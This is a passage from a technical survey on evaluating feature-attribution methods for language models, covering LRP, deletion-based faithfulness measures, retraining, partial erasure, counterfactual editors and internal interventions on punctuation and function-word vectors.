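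Hao suggests that determiners adjust the strength of the noun's signal. In longer sentences, they may also help identify the subject. The model's accuracy on sentences like "The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs" rose from 65% to 84% when the first word was "The" instead of "the". Capitalised "The" nearly always begins a sentence, where subjects are common, so a high score for "The" could accurately reflect the model.

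That can't explain the two-word template, where accuracy was 100% with or without the capital. Part of the reason may be that LRP's word scores, together with the shares it assigns to the network's bias terms, must add up to the output. Here the output is the difference between the scores of the two verb forms. If the noun receives more than that difference, something else must receive a negative score, and "The" is the only other word. Noun and determiner scores had a correlation of −0.73 across the templates, as expected if they often offset each other.

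Hao's strongest evidence that LRP reflects the model is that the subject tended to have the highest score more often in templates where the model was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.65. Random scores would not reliably produce this pattern, though ten templates are few. Some low counts also have a good explanation. In "The farmers smile and swim", "smile" already shows that the second verb should be plural, so the model can predict it without using "farmers".

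In *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) found a more extreme mismatch. They used contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into the part that comes from a chosen word and the rest. For English and Dutch sentences, they checked whether the subject scored higher for the verb form that agreed with it than for the other form.

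An English LSTM with an attention layer chose the right verb for 99.3% of simple plural subjects, such as "The boys", but the subject's score favoured the right verb for only 11.7%. For singular subjects, the figures were 94.0% and 93.3%. The Dutch version had a similar gap for plural subjects, with 94.0% accuracy and 25.9% for the scores.

The model isn't to blame here. "The boy" and "The boys" differ only in the noun, so a model that chooses correctly after both must be using the noun. Kersten and colleagues leave the cause open, but the scores may be less wrong than they look. Suppose that positive numbers favour the plural verb:

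| | Noun | Everything else | Total | Predicted verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy" | −5 | +3 | −2 | Singular |
| "The boys" | −1 | +3 | +2 | Plural |

The noun in "The boys" has a negative score and fails the test, although "boys" favours the plural by 4 points more than "boy" does. The result depends on where the method sets its zero. Comparing the scores of "boy" and "boys" would avoid this problem.

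### Artificial languages

Another way to reduce doubts about the model is to use an artificial language with a few strict rules. *Finding Structure in Language Models*, a 2024 thesis, justifies this on the grounds that the data language models learn from are highly complex and have an unknown underlying distribution. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, removed any doubt about how small LSTMs worked by setting their weights by hand.

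In one task, the network had to detect whether a string contained certain letters in a certain order, such as an *a* followed at any distance by a *b*. For the string *aacb*, the answer is yes because of the two *a*s and the *b*, and the *c* is irrelevant. Hao built two networks that solved this task perfectly in different ways, and applied occlusion, gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP to them. For at least one of the networks, the methods highlighted the *c* or failed to highlight one of the *a*s. Across the full set of tests, all five methods produced some scores that Hao considers wrong.

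Highlighting the *c* is clearly an error, but missing an *a* may not be. If occlusion removes one *a*, the other still comes before the *b*, so the answer stays the same. By occlusion's definition, the removed *a* should score zero, even though Hao counts both *a*s as important. Knowing exactly how a model works therefore doesn't tell us how to divide credit between interchangeable tokens.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, scored pairs of tokens instead. For two words that are each present (1) or absent (0), a simple measure of their interaction is

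$$I_{12} = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The interaction between the two words distinguishes the three models in which every word has a Shapley value of ½. It is 1 if the model needs both words, 0 if it averages them and −1 if either word is enough.

Jumelet and Zuidema trained small LSTMs to tell well-formed strings from slightly corrupted ones until the models made no mistakes, which the researchers argue is possible only by learning the rules. In one language, the first two symbols had to be identical and the rest were random. A faithful method should therefore find the strongest interaction between the first two symbols. The researchers ranked this pair's interaction from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest), with 0.5 expected by chance.

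The result often depended on the reference input. A method that removes both symbols and records the change in output scored 0.49 when it replaced them with zeros and 1.00 when it took replacements from well-formed strings. Another method, Archipelago, scored 1.00 with corrupted strings as the reference but only 0.24 with well-formed ones. In a second language, of nested round and square brackets, zeros were again a mediocre choice. The best reference swapped round brackets for square ones and vice versa. This swap has no obvious equivalent in English.

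The results did not hold for natural language. Jumelet and Zuidema applied some of the same methods to RoBERTa, which they had trained to judge whether English sentences were grammatical, and checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically. This time zeros were among the best references, with scores of 0.70 to 0.75 for three of the four methods. Replacing words with ones sampled from a large collection of books lowered one method's score to 0.49.

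They call this the attribution generalisation problem and offer two explanations. Either success on an artificial language doesn't predict success on English, or RoBERTa relies less on grammatical links than they assumed, in which case a faithful method should not have found those links.

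## Deleting or replacing the highlighted words

Planted cues and grammar rules come with known answers, but most texts don't. On ordinary text, researchers usually delete the highlighted words and see how the model's output changes. Let $x$ be the text, $r$ the highlighted words, $x \setminus r$ the text without them, and $f$ the model's confidence in the label it predicted for the whole text. The two standard measures are

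$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Suppose a model is 95% confident that a review is positive. If its confidence falls to 40% without the highlighted words and to 90% with those words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Good highlights have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. (Kamp, Bakker and Blok swap the two when they define them in words, but their formulas agree with these.)

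The two measures can disagree about the same highlight. In "This movie is great. I love it", either "great" or "love" may be enough for the model's prediction. If a method then highlights only "great", sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both close to 0, which is ideal for sufficiency but normally the worst score for comprehensiveness. Both scores are correct, because the prediction barely changes when "great" is the only word kept or the only word deleted.

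Some attribution methods also have a built-in advantage. When a method highlights a single word, comprehensiveness equals that word's occlusion score, so no method can beat occlusion if both hide words in the same way. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) searched directly for the sets of words with the best scores. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times per explanation. Even the simplest search, which drew random sets of words and kept the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. It is therefore easy to get a good score by optimising for it. Whether a good score also reflects what the model relied on depends on how deleting words affects the model.

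### Broken text

Deletion tests share a weakness with occlusion, LIME and SHAP. The model's confidence may fall because a text with missing words is unlike its training data, not because the deleted words were evidence for its prediction. Hase and colleagues credit the most concrete version of this objection to Hooker and colleagues but find it incomplete. They argue that for a single trained model, the cause of the fall is not in doubt, since only the words changed.

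Their own objection is that, on unfamiliar input, a model's output depends partly on its random starting weights and on training settings unrelated to the data. The fall therefore doesn't reflect only what the model learned from its data, as people expect of an attribution. Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the word with a mask token always produces the same input, a lone mask, and nothing in the training data determines the output for it. Suppose one training run gives the lone mask a 50% chance of being positive and another gives it 90%. A word that both models rate as 95% positive then has a comprehensiveness of 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

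This matters for word-class profiles because some deletions do more damage than others. Take the sentence "The ships are large." Without the full stop, it could be a headline or a text message. Without the determiner, it is still a correct sentence. Without the noun, it becomes "The are large.", which isn't English. One can think of the fall in confidence after deleting token *i* as

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) = e_i + b_i$$

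where $e_i$ is the effect of the lost evidence and $b_i$ the effect of the broken text. If $b_i$ is typically 0.10 for nouns and 0.01 for determiners, a method that highlights random nouns will have ten times the comprehensiveness of one that highlights random determiners, even if the model relies on neither.

The damage also depends on the training data, so it can't be predicted from grammar alone. For example, e-SNLI contains hardly any texts without full stops, so deleting a full stop might disturb a model trained on it more than one trained on social media posts. No one appears to have published measurements of how much deleting a full stop, a determiner or a noun disturbs a model in this way.

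Hase and colleagues compared five ways of hiding words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on natural language inference and on the sentiment of sentences about films, then hid a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. They hid the same tokens in all five ways, so any difference in accuracy comes from how the tokens were hidden.

Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and with a technique that leaves the text unchanged but stops the model from attending to the hidden tokens. Replacing embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy on the film sentences by up to 10.5 percentage points more than mask tokens did. Cutting tokens out of the text lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. The fifth method, averaging over likely words suggested by a language model, was often more than 10 points worse than the best. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy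 as a sign of how familiar the input is, but that is doubtful for this last method, because replacing "good" with "bad" gives a natural text that still misleads the model.

### Training on incomplete text

Hooker and colleagues address the problem with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They delete the highlighted words from both the training and test texts, train a new model on what is left, and measure how far accuracy falls. The incomplete test texts then resemble the texts the new model was trained on. Hase and colleagues point out that ROAR can only evaluate a large set of explanations at once, not the explanation of one prediction.

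Redundant words are a problem for ROAR too, because if it deletes "great", the new model can learn from "love", and accuracy hardly falls. Madsen and colleagues' recursive version for text scores the remaining words again after each round of retraining, so the attribution method can highlight "love" in the next round.

High accuracy after retraining shows that the remaining text still contains evidence about the label, but the original model may have ignored that evidence. The new model can also learn to predict the label from where words were deleted. If a method highlights late positions in negative reviews and early ones in positive reviews, and the software replaces each highlighted word with a mask token, the positions of the masks reveal the label. Accuracy would then stay high however important the deleted words were.

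Hase and colleagues prefer to explain and test the same model. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This training lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets. On incomplete texts, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between ways of hiding words almost disappeared.

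The new training also changed how the attribution methods compared. The table shows results for BERT on SNLI, in percentage points, averaged over highlights of different lengths. "Prepared" means the model had trained on incomplete texts.

| | Sufficiency, normal model | Sufficiency, prepared model | Comprehensiveness, normal model | Comprehensiveness, prepared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
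| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

Anchors, a method that looks for a few words that almost guarantee the prediction, beat LIME on sufficiency on the normal model but did worse on the prepared one. LIME's lead over integrated gradients on sufficiency shrank from 24 points on the normal model to 6 on the prepared one. The negative value for random search means that it found words on which the normal model was more confident than on the whole text, which it could no longer do on the prepared model. Hase and colleagues conclude that the measures are easier to optimise when the inputs are unfamiliar, because some odd fragments push a model's confidence close to 0 or 1.

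However, the prepared model is a different model and may rely on different words. Someone who wants to understand a classifier already in use can't replace it with one that is easier to test.

How vectors were reduced to scores also affected these results. Hase and colleagues summed the components of the plain gradient, and this score did so much worse than the other methods that they left it out of their main comparison. In BERT, as explained earlier, that sum can consist of rounding errors, so its poor result is not evidence against using the gradient's norm.

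### Partial erasure

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, try to avoid broken text by erasing parts of words. If a token's score $s_i$ lies between 0 and 1, they keep each component of its embedding with probability $s_i$ and set the others to zero:

$$x'_i = m_i \odot x_i, \qquad m_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(s_i)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying component by component. With 768 components, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 614 of them. This measures sufficiency. To measure comprehensiveness, each component is kept with probability $1 - s_i$, so the tokens with the highest scores lose the most components. Both measures depend on all the scores, so nobody has to choose a *k*.

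They also divide by the effect of blanking the whole text. If the model in the first example is 50% confident on a blank input, comprehensiveness becomes 0.55 / (0.95 − 0.50) = 1.22. A value above 1 means deleting the highlighted words lowers confidence more than deleting everything does. This can happen when the remaining words point to the other label.

Zhao and Aletras compared the old and new measures by pairing each real attribution with random scores for the same text and counting how often each measure rated the real one higher. They used four tasks, three BERT-type models and five attribution methods. For comprehensiveness, the real attribution was rated higher in 39.4% of cases with the old measure and 52.9% with the new one. For sufficiency, the share rose from 34.9% to 46.2%.

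These results are poor, since random guessing would get 50%. Ties may be part of the reason. The formulas replace negative drops with 0, so a real and a random attribution can both score 0, which counts as a failure to pick the real one. The comparison also assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random ones, which could be wrong for some methods. DeepLIFT's share was among the lowest under the old comprehensiveness, at 37.2%, and the highest under the new one, at 56.1%.

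Partial erasure also makes the input unnatural. It damages the input more gradually than deletion does, but no word has an embedding in which a fifth of the components are zero, so the model hasn't seen such vectors in training on ordinary text.

The measures also compare different amounts of information, as Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, because a method with high scores for most tokens keeps more of the text than a method with a few high scores. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on film reviews, random scores kept the equivalent of 80 words on average, integrated gradients 18, and value zeroing 8. Random scores then had better sufficiency than every established method in the comparison.

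Their remedy is to raise each score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same share $\pi$ of the text:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 add up to the equivalent of 1.4 words kept. Raising them to the power $\alpha = 2$ gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01, which add up to about one word, and leaves the ranking unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the calculation for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results.

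Huang and Chan tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on five tasks. After controlling for the amount of text, they found that all the established methods had better average sufficiency than random scores. But most methods did better only when more than about half of the text remained. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. The second explanation would make most word-class counts less reliable, because they include only the top few tokens.

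For comprehensiveness, some methods were no better than random scores. Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average on both models. For one of the models, this average depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the normalised values ran from 1.56 to 2.40, compared with less than 0.82 on the other four tasks. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 on that model, below attention and value zeroing (0.57 each) and above random scores (0.50).

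### Fluent replacements

Text with gaps is an even bigger problem for models that predict the next token, because they did not train on such text. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024), a second language model fills the gaps with new words.

The procedure first removes the 10% of tokens with the highest scores. The second model, called the editor, has learned to rewrite texts to fit a given label. It fills the gaps with words that should push the first model towards its second most likely label. If the prediction doesn't change, the procedure removes another 10%, up to half the text. A method counts as more faithful if the editor has to replace fewer tokens to change the prediction.

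Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh first checked how unfamiliar the altered texts were to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They called a text unfamiliar if its probability under the model was lower than that of 99% of the original texts. For a version of Gemma tuned to follow general instructions, replacing tokens with mask tokens made 93 to 99% of the film sentences unfamiliar, and deleting tokens made 20 to 81% unfamiliar, depending on the attribution method that chose the tokens. The three editors made 1 to 11% unfamiliar.

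For a version fine-tuned on the sentiment task, at most 2.3% of the texts were unfamiliar, whatever replaced the tokens. Deletion may still be unsafe for fine-tuned classifiers. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that fine-tuning makes a model worse at detecting odd text, and a model that doesn't detect a broken sentence may still respond to it arbitrarily.

The table shows the average share of tokens that the editors had to replace in film sentences. If the prediction never changed, the text counts as 50%. The ranges cover the three editors.

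| | Fine-tuned Gemma (%) | Instruction-tuned Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 32.2–34.8 | 40.3–42.0 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 32.6–35.6 | 40.6–42.2 |
| Occlusion | 33.4–36.6 | 40.8–41.5 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5–41.8 | 42.9–43.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.7–45.8 | 44.0–45.4 |
| SHAP | 44.1–45.9 | 43.5–44.0 |
| Random scores | 44.3–46.0 | 44.3–44.8 |

Integrated gradients did no better than random scores here, but it approximated the integral with only five steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend at least 20. On news articles, no method consistently beat random scores for the instruction-tuned model.

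When the editor replaces words with natural text, it adds evidence as well as removing it. This probably favors methods that highlight content words. If the gap in "The film is great." is at "great", the editor can write "awful" and change the label. If the gap is at "The" or at the full stop, few fluent replacements would make the review negative. An attribution method that picked adjectives without using the model would therefore do well. The success of the gradient norms may partly reflect the preference for content words that Kamp and colleagues found in their e-SNLI study.

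### Recent methods for large language models

Most papers that propose new attribution methods still rely on simple deletion tests. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) is one example. Its method starts from the vector representing the predicted word and carries it back through the network to the input, treating each layer as linear. To test the method, Jantsch and colleagues first zeroed the embeddings of the most important tokens, then those of all the other tokens instead, and recorded the probability of the correct next token each time. The table shows the difference between the two results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Higher values are better.

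| | Completing facts | Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention, mean over layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The plain gradient is close to random here, while integrated gradients does well on SQuAD. With Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's editors, the ranking was reversed. The experiments use different models, tasks and replacements, and may also reduce the gradient to a single score differently. Replacing embeddings with zeros may also favor integrated gradients, because its reference input often consists of zeros.

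Jantsch and colleagues concede that zeros may create unfamiliar inputs, so they compared some of their scores with a more careful intervention that swaps activations between runs. They found good agreement, but the comparison covered attention heads, so it doesn't show that the scores for words are right.

Models that write out their reasoning need something more, because the prompt can influence the answer through the steps in between. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE for this. The usual approach scores the prompt separately for each piece of text under study and adds up the scores, which leaves out any influence that passes through earlier steps. CAGE also scores the earlier steps. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the weights $w_{ti}$ leading into each generated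 piece *t* add up to 1. The total influence of prompt piece *i* on *t* is then

$$a_{ti} = w_{ti} + \sum_{g} w_{tg}\, a_{gi}$$

where the sum covers all the pieces *g* that the model generated before *t*.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes one reasoning step before its answer. The step depends on the first sentence with weight 0.9 and on the second with weight 0.1. The answer depends on the first sentence with weight 0.1, on the second with 0.3 and on the reasoning step with 0.6. The usual approach would rank the second sentence higher, at 0.3 against 0.1, because it counts only the answer's direct dependence on each sentence. CAGE adds the dependence through the reasoning step, which gives the first sentence 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the second 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

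Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five attribution methods to supply the basic scores. They replaced the sentences of the prompt with end-of-text tokens, starting with the most important, and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. CAGE beat the usual approach in all 80 comparisons in their main results. The average improvement was 16% on maths problems and 11% on the other two datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck, even though many of the comparisons share the same texts.

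They also inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the real sentences of the maths problems and checked whether each real sentence received a roughly equal share of the attribution. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. An equal share is a questionable target, since one sentence of a problem may matter more than another.

These experiments delete whole sentences, so a sentence's nouns, determiners and full stop disappear together. The formula would also work for single tokens and could then measure how much of a full stop's influence on an answer passes through the reasoning, but Walker and Ewetz do not report this.

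Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid both gaps and editors by averaging over every token that could have stood in a given place. Let $q_i(v)$ be the probability that token *v* stands at position *i*, given the rest of the prompt. One can calculate it from the model's own next-token probabilities. The score is

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_v q_i(v)\, P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with } v \text{ at } i)}$$

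A positive score means that the actual token makes the response more likely than a typical replacement would.

The formula limits the scores of predictable tokens. The sum in the denominator includes the actual token, so it can't be smaller than that token's own term, $q_i\, P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})$. It follows that

$$A_i \le -\log q_i$$

A full stop with a probability of 95% can score at most 0.05, and a noun with a probability of 5% can score up to 3.0, even if both are essential to the response. The method itself is therefore partly responsible for the low scores of function words and punctuation. This is reasonable for measuring how much information a token adds, since a predictable token adds little. But a low score for a comma doesn't show that the model can do without it.

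Shilpika and colleagues found that tokens with scores near zero mostly had few plausible replacements, as expected from this limit. They compared their method with five others on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two related measures, and report that it was usually better or close behind. The comparison covers only seven prompts and six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

### Results by token type

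None of these papers breaks down comprehensiveness or sufficiency by token type in its main results. They only remark on single tokens. Zhao and Aletras mention that the words DeepLIFT ranked most important in a medical abstract included "from" and "in" as well as the name of a drug. Shilpika and colleagues found high scores for the label "Question" in a prompt, but a score near zero for the question mark at the end of "When was the Cassini launched?".

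A breakdown would not be difficult. For each class *c*, one could delete only the highlighted tokens of that class, $r_c$, and compare the result with deleting equally many random tokens of the same class, $r'_c$, from the same text:

$$\big[f(x) - f(x \setminus r_c)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) - f(x \setminus r'_c)\big]$$

If deleting any determiner damages the text to about the same degree, comparing highlighted determiners with others cancels out that damage. A larger effect from deleting the highlighted ones would mean that the method had picked determiners that mattered more to the model. This comparison wouldn't work for a class with only one token in the text, such as a single full stop, because there would be no other token to compare it with.

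The strongest evidence against deletion tests seems to come from the study of random labels, where both measures were close to 0 for every method and so missed the plain gradient's bias. On the dataset of various punctuation marks, all values were within 0.07 of 0, and the plain gradient's were all 0.00. Kamp, Bakker and Blok conclude that the measures can't detect biased methods when the model has failed to learn its task. They also suggest that values near 0 can confirm that a model found no accidental cues in the data.

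If a network gives every input a probability of about 0.5, then $f(x)$, $f(r)$ and $f(x \setminus r)$ are all about 0.5, and both measures are about 0 for any highlights. These values are correct, because the network doesn't rely on any of the words, but they are useless for choosing between methods. Someone who looked at only one measure could also be misled, since 0 is the ideal value for sufficiency but a bad one for comprehensiveness.

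There is another possible reason for the low values. Kamp, Bakker and Blok define the measures by the probability of the true label, whereas Hase and colleagues use the label that the model predicted. When the true labels are random, this makes a great difference. Suppose deleting a comma lowers the probability of label 1 from 0.9 to 0.5. If the true label is 1, the drop is 0.4. If it is 0, the probability of the true label rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the drop is −0.4. Random labels make both cases equally common, so the average is

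$$\tfrac12(0.4) + \tfrac12(-0.4) = 0$$

even though the network depends heavily on the comma. If the calculation followed the definition, values near 0 are much weaker evidence than they seem that these networks hardly responded to any single token. Repeating it with the predicted label would show whether the networks ignored the tokens that the plain gradient highlighted, and so whether its bias came from the method or from the networks.

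## Interventions on punctuation and function words inside models

Deleting a comma from a text removes both the mark itself and a position where the model may store information about the words before it, so a deletion test can't show which of the two mattered. To separate them, researchers can leave the text unchanged and alter the vectors inside the model. Nearly all of this work uses decoder-only models, whereas most word-class counts come from BERT-type models.

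### The token and its position

Let $h_i^{(l)}$ be the vector at position *i* after layer *l*. At layer 0 this is the input embedding, so the vector of a full stop encodes only the token's identity and, in some models, its position. Each later layer mixes in information from other positions.

An attribution at the input layer scores the tokens, while one at a later layer scores the vectors that have formed at their positions. For gradients, the chain rule connects the two:

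$$\nabla_{x_i} f = \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial h_j^{(l)}}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{h_j^{(l)}} f$$

where *j* runs over all positions. At the input layer, the gradient for "great" includes any influence that "great" has through the full stop's position. At layer *l*, that influence counts towards the full stop's position instead.

Take the text "great." and two toy models. Both copy the information from "great" to the second position in layer 1 and read their answer from there. One copies it whatever the second token is, so its output is $g$, the value of "great". The other copies it only if the second token is a full stop, so its output is $g \cdot m$, where $m$ is 1 for a full stop and 0 otherwise. With $g = 1$, integrated gradients with a reference of zero gives these scores:

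| | "great", input layer | Full stop, input layer | "great", layer 1 | Full stop, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies to any token | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies only to a full stop | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |

All eight scores are correct. The information stored at the full stop is enough to justify highlighting it at layer 1, but highlighting it at the input layer is justified only if the model depends on the mark itself, here as a signal to collect information. Gradient × input, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP usually work at the input layer, whereas attention weights from later layers score positions.

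### What the vectors at filler tokens contain

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text they could recover from a single position. They took the vectors at that position from all layers, combined them into one vector $e_i$, and trained a copy of the model to reproduce the earlier words $w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}$ from it. The score is

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

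and a low value means that the text is easy to recover. On fragments of Wikipedia articles, determiners and punctuation had the lowest average scores in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models they examined. Nouns had some of the highest.

Token identity can't easily explain this. The word "ships" reveals more about the text before it than a comma does, so nouns would do better if the vectors held only the tokens themselves. The vectors at commas and determiners must therefore hold more information from elsewhere in the text, or hold it in a form that is easier to read.

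McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, ran a similar test on full stops in seven language models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. They trained a small transformer to reproduce a whole sentence or list from the vector at its closing full stop, and counted only word-for-word matches as correct. The transformer was correct every time for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", typically more than 85% of the time for lists of three to five nouns, and more than 50% of the time for complex sentences.

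The perfect result does not establish that the full stop is special. With 80 nouns and 16 verbs, there are about 102,000 possible simple sentences. Telling them apart takes about 17 bits, which is little information for a vector with at least 1,600 components. The small transformer also succeeded with vectors from the first layer, where attention has mixed the positions only once. Those 17 bits might end up at any position as a by-product of mixing, whether or not later layers use them. Comparing the result with those from other positions and from a network with random weights would show how special the full stop is.

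McCoy and colleagues also edited the full stop's vector to exchange one noun for another, and the small transformer then produced the changed sentence. As they acknowledge, this shows how their own transformer decodes the vector, not how the language model uses it. In another experiment, they edited the vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b at every position and layer where their analysis called for a change, and let the model itself answer. Across 31 types of edit, it responded as intended 90% of the time on average. So GPT-OSS uses this kind of information, but not only at punctuation marks. They approximated its vectors best when they assumed that every token's vector also describes the tokens before it.

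In *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) propose that function tokens activate the features from the context that best predict what comes next. They define function tokens purely by frequency, as the 122 most common tokens in a large training corpus. Together, these tokens make up 40% of the corpus.

The main evidence comes from Gemma 2 9B and a sparse autoencoder that splits the model's vectors into about a million features. The researchers ran the model on about 5 million tokens of text and linked a token to a feature if the feature was active on that token at least once. In layer 20, the full stop alone was linked to 51% of the active features, and the ten most common tokens together were linked to 76%.

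Frequency could produce much of this result. If a feature is active on a share $r$ of all tokens, regardless of which tokens they are, the chance that a token with $n$ occurrences gets a link to it is

$$1 - (1-r)^n \approx 1 - e^{-rn}$$

If a feature is active on one token in 100,000, a token that occurs 200,000 times has an 86% chance of being linked to it, and one that occurs 100 times has a 0.1% chance. Common tokens would therefore be linked to most features even if the model treated them like any other token. The text was the same for every layer, so frequency doesn't explain why the full stop's share rose from 23% in layer 9 to 51% in layer 20. But each layer has its own autoencoder, so the features also differ between layers.

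The choice of autoencoder especially affects whether features for function words appear causally necessary. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares two families of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of features that respond to the same token. The results from the two families matched on whether a feature was necessary or redundant for 93% of the pairs for code and mathematics tokens, but for only 29% of the pairs for function words.

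### Removing filler words from questions

Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted classes of tokens from two tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and BABILong, in which the facts needed for an answer are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. In one condition, they asked GPT-4o to delete only the stop words and punctuation marks that didn't affect the meaning.

| Accuracy of Llama 3 8B | MMLU | BABILong |
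|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.430 | 0.388 |
| Without punctuation | 0.419 | 0.359 |
| Without articles | 0.415 | 0.389 |
| Without stop words | 0.365 | 0.331 |
| Without stop words and punctuation | 0.351 | 0.307 |
| Without the tokens GPT-4o chose | 0.403 | 0.360 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25. Deleting stop words reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy above chance by 36%, and deleting punctuation reduced it by 6%. Three other models also lost more accuracy on MMLU without stop words (3.0 to 6.4 percentage points) than without punctuation (0.7 to 1.4 points).

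Razzhigaev and colleagues take these drops as a sign that models keep important context in filler tokens. But deleting stop words can also change the meaning of the text, as when a question about which statement is not true loses its "not". Deleting punctuation can do the same by turning 3.5 into 35.

The GPT-4o condition answers this objection only in part. GPT-4o was instructed to delete the stop words and punctuation that contributed least if deleting all of them would change the meaning, so some loss of meaning was allowed. On BABILong, Mistral 7B (0.312 against 0.314) and Qwen2.5 1.5B (0.308 against 0.322) also did slightly worse on GPT-4o's version than on the text without any stop words or punctuation. If GPT-4o had deleted only harmless tokens, its version should have been easier. It may have made other mistakes while editing such long texts.

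Even perfectly edited text would be unlike ordinary training data, and the results couldn't show whether models need these tokens as words or as places to store information.

### Changing the vectors at punctuation marks

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used a narrower intervention. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, they found a direction in the space of internal vectors that runs from negative to positive sentiment. One can remove the sentiment at a position, and leave everything else there unchanged, by subtracting the part of the vector that lies along this direction. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction,

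$$h_i' = h_i - (h_i \cdot u)\,u$$

On sentences from film reviews, removing the direction everywhere reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 76%, while removing it only at commas reduced it by 36%. If a model started at 90% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%, its accuracy would fall to about 60% in the first case and 76% in the second.

A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have moved the information there from other words and then used it. The intervention left the text intact and removed only one component from each vector, so the unfamiliar-input objection is much weaker here than for deletion tests. Such summaries also appear outside punctuation. In short artificial reviews that end "Conclusion: This movie is", GPT-2 collected the sentiment at the word "movie".

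In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether punctuation plays a similar role in reasoning. They trained GPT-2 Small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer true, false or unknown to questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" All three models were at least 93% accurate.

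The researchers set the vectors at all full stops and the question mark to zero, one layer at a time. If accuracy collapsed, they called punctuation necessary in that layer. They then kept only those vectors and set all others to zero. If accuracy stayed high, they called punctuation sufficient. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

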